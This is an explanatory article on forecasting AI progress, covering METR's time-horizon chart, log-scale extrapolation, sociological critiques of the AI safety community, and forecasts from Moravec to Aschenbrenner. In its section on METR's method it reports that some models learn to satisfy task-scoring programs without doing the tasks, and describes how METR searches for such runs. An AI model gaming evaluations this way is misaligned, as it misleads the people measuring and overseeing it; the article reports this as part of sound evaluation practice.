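# Trend Extrapolation and Distrust of Numbers in Forecasting AI Progress

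## What are the two ways of reading an AI progress chart?

Forecasts of artificial intelligence often begin with a chart of past progress. The best-known chart comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems. METR introduced it in March 2025 and has revised it several times, most recently in November 2026. The horizontal axis shows when each model was released. The vertical axis shows the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes, so a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours. METR calculates time horizons from the results of models and people on a common set of software tasks, and the points lie close to a rising straight line. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software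 Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, reported that the time horizon of the strongest models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024.

An extrapolator, someone who forecasts AI by extending measured trends, wants to know how fast the line is rising and when it will reach a level that matters. Benjamin Todd read the chart this way in *The most important graph in AI*, written the week METR released it. He focused on when AI will be able to do AI research. He argued that progress will continue or speed up if AI systems reach that level by 2030, and slow down otherwise. When he extended the line, it appeared to reach "AGI", roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, by 2028.

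A critic of quantification, meaning a scholar or writer who treats AI metrics as social products, starts by asking how the chart was made: who chose the tasks, whose working hours were used as the measure, and what sorts of work the test left out. The critic also asks what investors, governments and AI companies do differently once they have seen the line. Someone can ask all this while accepting every plotted point, so the two readers may not disagree about the data.

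### What a straight line on a log plot means

Most AI progress charts are log plots, where equal vertical distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 32 to 64. On an ordinary axis, where equal distances represent equal additions, it is as tall as the step from 32 to 33.

The doubling time of a quantity that grows exponentially is how long it takes to double. Suppose that something starts at 1 and has a doubling time of four months:

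| Months elapsed | Size | Doublings so far (height on a log plot) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 12 | 8 | 3 |
| 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 20 | 32 | 5 |
| 24 | 64 | 6 |

On an ordinary axis that goes up to 64, the sizes from the first year all sit in the bottom eighth of the chart, and about half of the total rise comes in the last four months. On a log axis, the same sizes rise by one equal step every four months and form a straight line.

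If the starting size is *x*₀ and the doubling time is *D*, then the size after a time *t* is *x* = *x*₀ · 2^(*t*/*D*). Taking logarithms to base 2 gives log₂ *x* = log₂ *x*₀ + *t*/*D*, which is a straight line with slope 1/*D*. A steeper line therefore means a shorter doubling time, and a line that bends upwards means the doubling time is shrinking.

Small differences in slope lead to large differences in forecasts. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of about 3.3 in one year and about 11 in two. If it doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 8 in one year and 64 in two. According to a May 2026 notice on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. For a model with a 16-hour time horizon, the slower trend would give about 170 hours two years later,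 or a month of full-time work. The faster trend would give 1,024 hours, or about six months.

Errors in the starting point matter much less. If METR had overstated today's horizon by a factor of two, the forecast date for any given level would move back by one doubling time, or four months on the faster trend. This is largely why extrapolators accept rough measurements. They worry more about whether the slope will hold, and they don't all assume that it will. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's revision of January 2026, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. It still gave a median of three years to AGI.

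The arithmetic applies to whatever quantity is on the vertical axis. That quantity comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. METR built its benchmark from more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It chose self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, which excludes work such as calming an angry client or deciding which research question deserves the next year. An extrapolator can reply that a narrow test may still track something broader, but a critic will ask how anyone could check that.

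### Studying the people who make the charts

Critics of quantification take much of their method from science and technology studies (STS), which examines how people make and use scientific knowledge and technology. An STS scholar asks who paid for a measurement, which conventions the measurers adopted, how they settled disagreements, and how other people came to rely on the result. These questions apply to good measurements as well as bad ones. Unemployment rates have this kind of history too, and few people take it as a reason to doubt that unemployment is real.

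In STS, an epistemic culture is the set of shared practices by which a community decides what counts as knowledge. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina developed the idea in *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) by comparing particle physicists with molecular biologists. Both groups did serious science but had different ideas of what it took to be sure of something. The physicists, working in very large collaborations, put great effort into understanding the errors of their own detectors, while the biologists more often varied a procedure until it worked.

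Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, applied this concept to the people who worry most about advanced AI. The paper appeared in a special issue of *First Monday* on AI and power. In the issue's introduction, quoted by Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. Although the issue was critical, the paper's own stated aim was descriptive.

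Ahmed and her co-authors studied how the AI safety community develops and sustains itself. They argued that several overlapping circles had merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Those circles had formed around effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices) and the study of threats to humanity's survival. The paper analysed four areas of the community's work: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. It argued that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other, and gave the example of an imagined computer science student who reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and spends her evenings on safety papers posted to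 the same forums. It also traced the community's funding, particularly the grants that Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund made in 2022 before his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt.

*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) had already described forecasting as a common feature of the AI safety field, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) had called it essential for planning research on AI safety and governance. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treat a forecast as a planning tool to be judged by its accuracy. The list from Ahmed and colleagues is distinctive because it also counts forecasting among the ways a community develops its ideas and passes them on. On this view, a newcomer who learns a doubling time on a forum is learning a claim about AI and also becoming part of the community.

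*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises the study as finding a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, an outsized influence on policy for a fairly small group, and a risk that everyone comes to think alike. Reporting from within the field points the same way. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, METR began as a project of another safety nonprofit, its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from funding and recruiting organisations linked to effective altruism. Coefficient Giving, the largest of those funders, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

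Ahmed and her co-authors call an understanding of the culture "crucial to evaluating these claims". That seems a good reason for outsiders to check the community's numbers, but weaker grounds for judging any one of them, including METR's trend line, because a close-knit group can recruit through its forecasts and still forecast well. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can rerun the fit, but they have to take more on trust where it keeps tasks private.

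The paper drew little argument from the community it describes. When someone shared it on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers post, it received three comments, none of which disputed or defended the findings. One reader struggled to get through the introduction and could not find a main takeaway. The person who had posted the link apologised and explained that someone else had written the paper. The third comment was about formatting.

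Other objections were more substantial. *Epistemic Norms* criticizes the study for describing the community richly but proposing no standards that would improve its research. Transformer made a similar charge of insularity, and one of its readers pointed out that most graduates of MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, publish at mainstream conferences. The reader also noted that the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, had worked closely with the team behind "AI as normal technology", a rival and much calmer view. The study deliberately does not examine neighbouring communities in any depth, so it cannot show that AI safety is more closed than academic AI ethics or particle physics.

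Ahmed's later position seems harsher. The hosts of the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* summarise her as saying that the community reproduces its own sense of urgency and that much of this has roots in American hostility to China. The slope of a measured trend cannot show whether she is right about those motives.

### Technical sceptics, and why the camps do not line up

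A third group of readers accepts measurement but disputes what a given chart shows. These technical sceptics want better numbers and often supply their own. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Ramez Naam grants that METR's chart may be correct about its benchmark but argues that the benchmark misrepresents real work. OpenAI and Google have released figures on how often AI succeeds at tasks inside their own companies. From these, Naam estimates that AI reaches an 80% success rate on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward for vague instructions and broken tools. Projections on METR's scale are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

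Naam anticipates extrapolators' reply that exponential growth quickly closes gaps of this size. Even a hundredfold gap is fewer than seven doublings, or a little over two years at four months each. He answers that the workplace figures are growing much more slowly than the projections, so the gap is widening. The dispute then depends on the growth rate of the workplace series, and the part he relies on covers only June to October 2026 at a single company. His horizons for recent models are also uncertain, because he estimates them from a different index with a rule of thumb. His case is serious, but it needs more months of data.

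Unreliability is another common complaint. In the discussion around Gary Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), the complaint is that a model that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks is very useful to a researcher who checks its output but disastrous for a firm that sends that output straight to customers.

The split between extrapolators and critics does not match the split between the "AI safety" camp, which worries about catastrophe from future systems, and the "AI ethics" camp, which works on harms from existing ones. Ahmed et al. note that people often frame these two camps as direct opponents, but plenty of distrust of the charts comes from the safety side. Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, told a reporter that people were reading too much into its graph, as Derek Thompson recounts. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) called speculation about horizons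 of months or years "fraught", partly because its tasks are self-contained while most months-long human projects need collaboration. Transformer, which receives AI safety funding, ran a piece called *Against the METR graph*.

Gregory Lewis (2026) may raise the most thorough doubts of this sort in *General capability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argues that to say AI is improving exponentially, one needs a scale on which each added unit always means the same amount of "better", as each added degree Celsius means the same amount of "hotter", and that no measure of AI capability has this property. He allows that benchmark scores can usually rank two models, but they cannot show how many times better one of them is. If he is right, the straightness of a trend line depends partly on the choice of axis as well as on the AI systems. METR tries to provide a real unit by using human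 working time. Hours are a consistent measure of time, but that doesn't establish whether a two-hour task demands twice the capability of a one-hour task.

Some critics of AI hype also rely on numbers. In September 2026, Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known figures in AI ethics, and Emily Bender accused AI companies of hype in an essay for MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition. They argued that talk of "runaway" models shifts responsibility from the companies to their products. Gebru's earlier study with Joy Buolamwini, *Gender Shades* (2018), tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. It found error rates as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women and no higher than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The study is a benchmark with a scoring rule, and it was persuasive because its numbers were hard to dispute.

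The meaning of "AI safety" is unsettled. On a simple account, it covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which would include *Gender Shades*. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that safety researchers and organisations talk about their field in ways that are in tension with this account.

METR's November 2026 revision of its time horizon plot shows how far the groups can overlap. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn in the second half of their title that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design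 new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Some capabilities still followed the exponential trend. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests, said he was not surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended work, and asked for much more research of this kind.

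## Where did the habit of extrapolating AI progress come from?

The earliest charts used to extrapolate AI progress plotted the power of computers. Forecasters estimated how much computing a human brain does, marked that level on the vertical axis and read off the year when an affordable machine would reach it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began making such estimates in the 1970s, and most later forecasts borrow something from him.

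### Computers measured against brains

As a student, Moravec tried to make a computer judge distance from pairs of images and found the computer far too slow. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls concluding that AI researchers were working with a tiny fraction of the computing power they needed. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. Moravec decided to estimate how much more computing power AI needed.

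Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) gives the fullest version of the calculation. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement, and robot vision programs did similar work. A human retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, and a program needed about 100 instructions for each one, so matching a retina took a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so Moravec estimated that matching all of it would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

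Moravec then plotted how much computing power $1,000 had bought since 1900. The line bent upwards on a log scale because the doubling time had shrunk from two years after the Second World War to about one year in the late 1990s. At that pace, cheap machines would match the computing power of a human brain in the 2020s.

Moravec supported his estimate of the brain's computing power with chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the power he estimated. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction, so the match fits many other estimates equally well.

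His figure for the brain grew a hundredfold over 25 years, although the date for a cheap machine barely moved:

| When | Operations per second to match a brain | When the hardware would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | 10¹² | In about ten years, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| 1988, in his book *Mind Children* | 10¹³ | Before 2010 for $10 million, by 2030 for $1,000 |
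| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | By about 2030 for $1,000 |

The last two dates agree because computing had become cheaper faster than he expected, which offset the higher target.

Moravec also argued that AI's record was disappointing because its computing power had stagnated. Computers grew about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers moved to ever cheaper machines, so the power behind a typical AI program stayed near one million instructions per second. When that power began to double every year, programs could soon read print, transcribe speech and drive long distances. Of Moravec's work, modern forecasters rely most on his claim that AI improves at the pace of its hardware.

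In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy objected that current ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase Moravec wanted. Extrapolating hardware prices could not settle their disagreement about whether hardware was the main obstacle.

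The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to people who worried about advanced AI by circulating it in an email headed *ANNOUNCEMENT: Moravec paper* (1998). In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he compared estimates of the brain's processing power with hardware trends and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century. He later wrote *Superintelligence*, which the imagined student in the study by Ahmed and colleagues reads first.

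### Kurzweil's single exponential

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for his work on speech and text recognition, turned the chart into a general theory of history. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he started from the common objection that exponential growth always runs out of room, as when rabbits in a new habitat multiply until the food is gone. He agreed that any one technology follows an S-curve, or sigmoid, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. But when one approach nears its limit, he argued, researchers move to another and a new S-curve begins, so that the successive curves together form one continuing exponential.

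Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart of 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years up to 1950, every two years up to 1966 and every year by 2001. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip that the industry also treated as a target, covered only integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

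Kurzweil explained the growth in computing power with a small model. Let *V* be the computing power that a fixed sum buys and *W* the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that *V* rises in proportion to *W*, and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*, because better computers help people design the next ones. Together these give d*W*/d*t* = *kW*, which is exponential growth. He then let spending on computing grow exponentially as well, at rate *b*, so that d*W*/d*t* = *k*e^(*bt*)*W*. The solution is *W* = *W*₀ · exp[(*k*/*b*)(e^(*bt*) − 1)], an exponential whose exponent grows exponentially. (The formula Kurzweil printed for this case reduces to an exponential in *t*², which grows more slowly, but the curve he fitted to his data has the faster form.) The result assumes that each addition to knowledge helps as much as the one before it.

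Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, extended the pattern from computers to change in general. He held that the rate of progress doubles every decade. A century of such doublings adds up to about 14,800 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. Kurzweil put the total at around 20,000 because he thought the acceleration was itself speeding up. He expected that by about 2045 change would be so fast that it would "rupture the fabric of human history", an event he called the Singularity.

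The evidence for these two claims is very different. Anyone can look up the prices and speeds of computers, but nobody has a unit for a "year of progress", so Lewis's objection that AI capability has no proper scale applies even more strongly to that claim.

### Milestones, ceilings and the complexity brake

Critics soon attacked the weaker claim. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, asked in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2001) whether such trends could predict anything or merely connected milestones that someone had picked arbitrarily. Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that the curves became clearer as he added more machines, and asked whether Lanier really imagined a calculator from 1901 with better price-performance than a computer from 2001. That is a good answer about computers, but it does not help with the wheel or the Cambrian explosion,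 where an author has to decide which events count and how to group them.

Theodore Modis, a physicist and professional forecaster, collected thirteen lists of turning points since the big bang in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002) and fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to them. He preferred the S-curve and concluded that change had already reached its maximum rate. Korotayev reanalysed Kurzweil's series in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018). In related work, he interprets the supposed singularity as more likely to be an inflection point, after which evolution slows down.

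Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, explained why early growth may not reveal a ceiling. An S-curve with ceiling *M* follows *X* = *M*/(1 + e^(−α(*t*−*t*₀))), which is almost exactly the exponential *M*e^(α(*t*−*t*₀)) in its early years. By the time the exponential is 15% above the S-curve, the quantity is at 13% of its ceiling and has less than an eightfold increase left. Modis also argued that a chain of S-curves cannot go on forever. Italian railways spread in three waves that together formed a larger S-curve, which also levelled off. Kurzweil accepted that the universe sets a limit but didn't expect computing to approach it this century.

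Modis is right that a cascade can have a ceiling, but his method gives little indication of where it is until growth has begun to slow, and his own ceilings turned out far too low. He expected internet use to stop growing at 72% of people in the United States and, in the next decade, at 33% outside America and the European Union. About two-thirds of the world was online by 2023. He thought the number of transistors on a chip could grow at most eightfold from the roughly three billion on Intel chips, but by 2023 Apple was selling a laptop processor with 92 billion.

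Modis's record on milestones is mixed. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update* notes that none of the great milestones the exponential predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 appeared, while the S-curve put the next one around 2033. Yet his *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* counts AI as a milestone on a par with the internet, years ahead of that schedule. The peak he placed in 2002 has also moved, as Modis (2026) writes that novelty "may soon begin slowing". Lanier's worry about who chooses the milestones applies to the S-curve as well as the exponential.

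Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked the assumption about knowledge in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They described a "complexity brake": as scientists learn more about a natural system such as the brain, they need more specialised knowledge and more elaborate theories, so each advance takes more work than the last. They argued that faster computers wouldn't remove this obstacle, because human-level software would require a deep scientific understanding of thought. Kurzweil answered in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011) that the brain must be simpler than it looks, because the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, which limits how much design information a brain can start with, and because much of the brain's structure repeats.

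Neither side predicted what happened next very well. Kurzweil called reverse-engineering the brain the "most compelling" route to intelligent software. Scientists have not done this, so Allen and Greaves look right about neuroscience. But engineers built capable language models without that understanding, by training large neural networks on huge amounts of text. Kurzweil had mentioned something like this in 2001 as another route.

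### From computers to training runs

A new generation of forecasters charted a different quantity. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) plotted the total computation that developers used to train a model, now usually called compute, and left out the price of computers. In the largest training runs, compute had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years would have given a sevenfold increase. OpenAI concluded that it was worth preparing for systems "far outside today's capabilities".

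OpenAI's trend in training compute was measured in AI itself, but it depended on which results OpenAI included. According to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, OpenAI chose results that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough published detail to estimate that compute. Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable. Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* that the same data could easily support the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's. If progress depends on an unsustainable increase in spending, it should slow when that increase does.

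The 3.4-month doubling time did not last. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, took about twice as much compute to train as AlphaGo Zero, the largest run on the 2018 chart. The trend implied several hundred times as much. Compute kept growing, but over the decade to 2022 the amount used to train notable models doubled closer to every six months.

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues then quantified the link between compute and performance in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained many models of different sizes and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Loss fell as a power law, which makes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. It was proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is compute, so ten times the compute cut loss by about 11%, and halving it would take about a million times as much. The pattern held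 over several orders of magnitude, so a developer could use small models to predict the loss of a large one, but not which skills it would have at that loss. Moravec had assumed that more computing would bring better AI, and Kaplan's team measured the relationship, but only for loss, which few people outside the field care about.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy (the funder now called Coefficient Giving), used compute trends to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect at least as large as the industrial revolution. Her draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) works in stages:

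1. Estimate the brain's computing power. Cotra used about 10¹⁵ operations per second, between Moravec's figure and Kurzweil's.
2. Use biology to guess how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. A child growing to adulthood lives for about 10⁹ seconds, which gives roughly 10²⁴ operations. All the nervous systems in evolutionary history give about 10⁴¹. Her other anchors fell in between, and most of her weight went to those that scaled up the neural networks of the time to the size of a brain.
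3. Lower the requirement each year as algorithms improve. She assumed it would halve every two to three years.
4. Estimate how much compute the largest project could afford. She had prices halving about every two and a half years, and spending starting at $1 billion in 2025 and doubling every two years until it reached about 1% of national income.
5. For each year, work out the probability that the affordable amount exceeds the required amount. The result is a distribution of dates, with a median of about 2050.

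Under Cotra's assumptions, the largest affordable training run becomes about 2.5 times more effective each year until spending reaches its cap, so a tenfold error in the computation required moves the date by only about two and a half years. Kurzweil had made the same point about his estimate of the brain's computing power. But Cotra's estimates based on a child's lifetime and on the whole of evolution differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, or more than forty years at that rate, so the weights she gives them still matter a good deal.

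Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who had written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, attacked the report in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and machine-learning systems use computation so differently that you can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other uses. The invention that leads to AGI would probably also change how much compute is needed, just as the transformer (the design behind today's language models) had changed what a given amount of compute could do. A smooth allowance for better algorithms doesn't capture that. He also noted that forecasters tended to place AI about thirty years ahead, as Cotra's median did, though he wrote that his own behaviour implied a median well before 2050.

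He presented Moravec's prediction of human-level AI by 2010 as an earlier failure of the same method. Readers objected that 2010 was Moravec's date for a $10 million supercomputer with enough power, and that *Mind Children* put human equivalence about forty years away, in 2028. They seem to be right about the text. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI, replied that Cotra's report was more useful as a rough bound on how long AI might take than as a way to pick the year. That is a reasonable defence, though a rough bound is much less than the report's detailed distribution suggests it can provide. In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to about 2040.

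### Straight lines on a graph

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, brought this reasoning to a much wider audience with *Situational Awareness* (2024). He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and said that the claim required only "believing in straight lines on a graph". He counted orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases, in effective compute, with bigger training runs adding about half an order of magnitude a year and better algorithms another half. Models also gained from what he called "unhobbling", such as giving a chatbot tools and letting it work through a long task. The four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken models, in his words, from a preschooler to a smart high-schooler, and he expected a similar jump by the end of 2027.

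On Aschenbrenner's assumptions, effective compute grows tenfold a year, against about 2.5-fold in Cotra's model. That difference explains much of the gap between his forecast of 2027 and hers of 2050. The rest comes from where each of them placed the target. Aschenbrenner's method here resembles Moravec's, whose chart matched computing power to living creatures and rated a self-driving van as equal to a housefly. Aschenbrenner's chart used schoolchildren. The trend may be sound in both cases, but the labels are judgements about what a given amount of computing is equivalent to.

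METR's time horizon is partly meant to replace such labels with test results, and METR publishes a confidence interval around each estimate. Forecasters now usually give probabilities over a range of years, where Moravec and Kurzweil mostly gave single dates. They still use the log plot, expect smooth trends to continue, and believe that compute drives much of the progress.

### How the early dates look now

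The hardware forecasts are old enough to check:

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: 10¹³ operations per second for $10 million before 2010 | Virginia Tech built such a machine by 2004 for about $6 million |
| Moravec, 1998: 10¹⁴ for $1,000 by about 2030 | A $2,000 graphics card from 2025 performs about 10¹⁴ simple arithmetic operations per second |
| Kurzweil, 2001: 2 × 10¹⁶ in a supercomputer by 2010 | China's Tianhe-2 passed this level in 2013 |
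| Kurzweil, 2001: 2 × 10¹⁶ for $1,000 around 2023 | The same graphics card falls short by a factor of nearly 400 |

Moravec's dates hold up well, although a graphics card's arithmetic operations aren't equivalent to the general-purpose instructions he counted. Kurzweil was close on supercomputers but badly wrong on cheap computers, because the yearly doubling he saw in the 1990s didn't continue. His claim that needing orders of magnitude more computing power would add only a few years was true only as long as that growth rate continued.

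The forecasts of intelligence are harder to score. By 2004 there was a computer with the power that Moravec had estimated in 1988 would match the human brain, but nothing like human intelligence followed. Either his estimate was too low or McCarthy was right that computing power was not enough. Kurzweil expected computers to read on their own during the 2010s, which language models roughly did by the end of the decade. He also expected researchers to reverse-engineer the brain and build an AI that could pass as human by 2029, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, and he has a bet on that date with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor. Aschenbrenner's forecast can't be scored yet because its date is still a year away.

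Some critics hold this history against today's forecasters, and a few trace it further back, to eugenics. An idea's origin is poor evidence about whether it is true. Of the ideas that forecasters inherited, the hardware trends have the best record. Using trends to make claims about human-level ability has a much worse record, and anyone who still does so should expect the same scrutiny that Kurzweil got.

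Agreement between forecasts is also weaker evidence when the forecasts share origins. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, treats the move towards earlier dates across surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models as a stronger signal because the methods are independent. They are only partly independent, since the people who answer surveys and trade on prediction markets have seen the compute charts too, and some of them will have read Aschenbrenner. The report also notes that the field has few resolved forecasts for checking anyone's calibration.

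## How is a modern AI trend line built and extended?

Moravec could draw his line from a list of computer prices, but METR has to build its vertical axis from test results before it can fit a trend. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, also has to build an axis for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the other measure that extrapolators often cite, but it uses a different method.

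### Timing people and running models

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a version of its test with 228 tasks. Sixty-six are very short software actions, 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and five are research-engineering problems from RE-Bench. A typical task is to write a particular function or train a simple classifier. Each task comes with a program that marks the answer pass or fail.

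METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and times how long they take. METR describes these people as professionals with about five years' experience on average, who generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. Each task typically gets about four human attempts. METR drops the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task length is two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half. When too few people succeed or nobody tries, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) put the share of tasks with estimated lengths at 29% in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

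METR times people who know nothing about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the code might finish much sooner.

METR then connects the AI model to a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools and work through many steps, and runs it on each task six to eight times. Some models learn to satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. METR searches the runs for this cheating with language models, with keywords and by hand, and several people review the suspicious runs before anyone changes a score. METR could count a cheating run as a failure, count it as a success or drop it from the data, and each choice gives a different horizon, especially for a strong model whose horizon depends on a handful of long tasks.

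The time horizon calculation doesn't include the AI's own speed. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can work alone for 12 hours.

### From passes and fails to a horizon

In a technical note of March 2026, METR set out the formulas. For each AI model, METR assumes that the chance *p* of completing a task depends on the task's length *t* as follows:

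*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shape that runs from 0 to 1. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR chooses *h* and β for each model by making this sum over all the tasks as large as possible:

Σ *w* [*S* log *p* + (1 − *S*) log(1 − *p*)]

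Here *S* is the share of runs in which the model passed the task. The sum is largest for the curve that makes the observed passes and failures most likely. The weight *w* is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, so a family of 20 similar tasks counts as much as four or five unrelated ones.

Solving the first formula for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate:

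*t* = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% this is just *h*, and at 80% it is *h*(1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's March figures are 11 hours 59 minutes at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%. Those two values imply a β of about 0.6, which gives this curve:

| Task length | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
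| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

Going from 50% to 80% reliability therefore means choosing tasks about a tenth as long.

A model's chance of success varies widely between tasks, even when its overall success rate is 50%. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all passes or all fails, whereas independent luck would produce about 60%. Someone who has learned which tasks suit a model can therefore succeed more often than the headline rate suggests.

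### Fitting and extending the line

METR then plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line by regression. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so its method doesn't force them to grow exponentially. METR also tried a straight line on an ordinary axis and a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date, but an exponential fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than either.

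The regression still needs a starting date, and the doubling time depends on it. METR published these figures in January 2026:

| Models included | Older suite (170 tasks) | Time Horizon 1.1 (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

All three doubling times in the last column were fitted to the same table of horizons. People who quote seven months and people who quote three may be using the same data and disagreeing only about how much of the past is relevant. The fit behind the 196-day figure also includes the old suite's values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because METR did not run those models on the new tasks.

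The choice of tasks also affects the trend line. With the new suite, the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different mix of difficulties, but it considers the new suite better overall.

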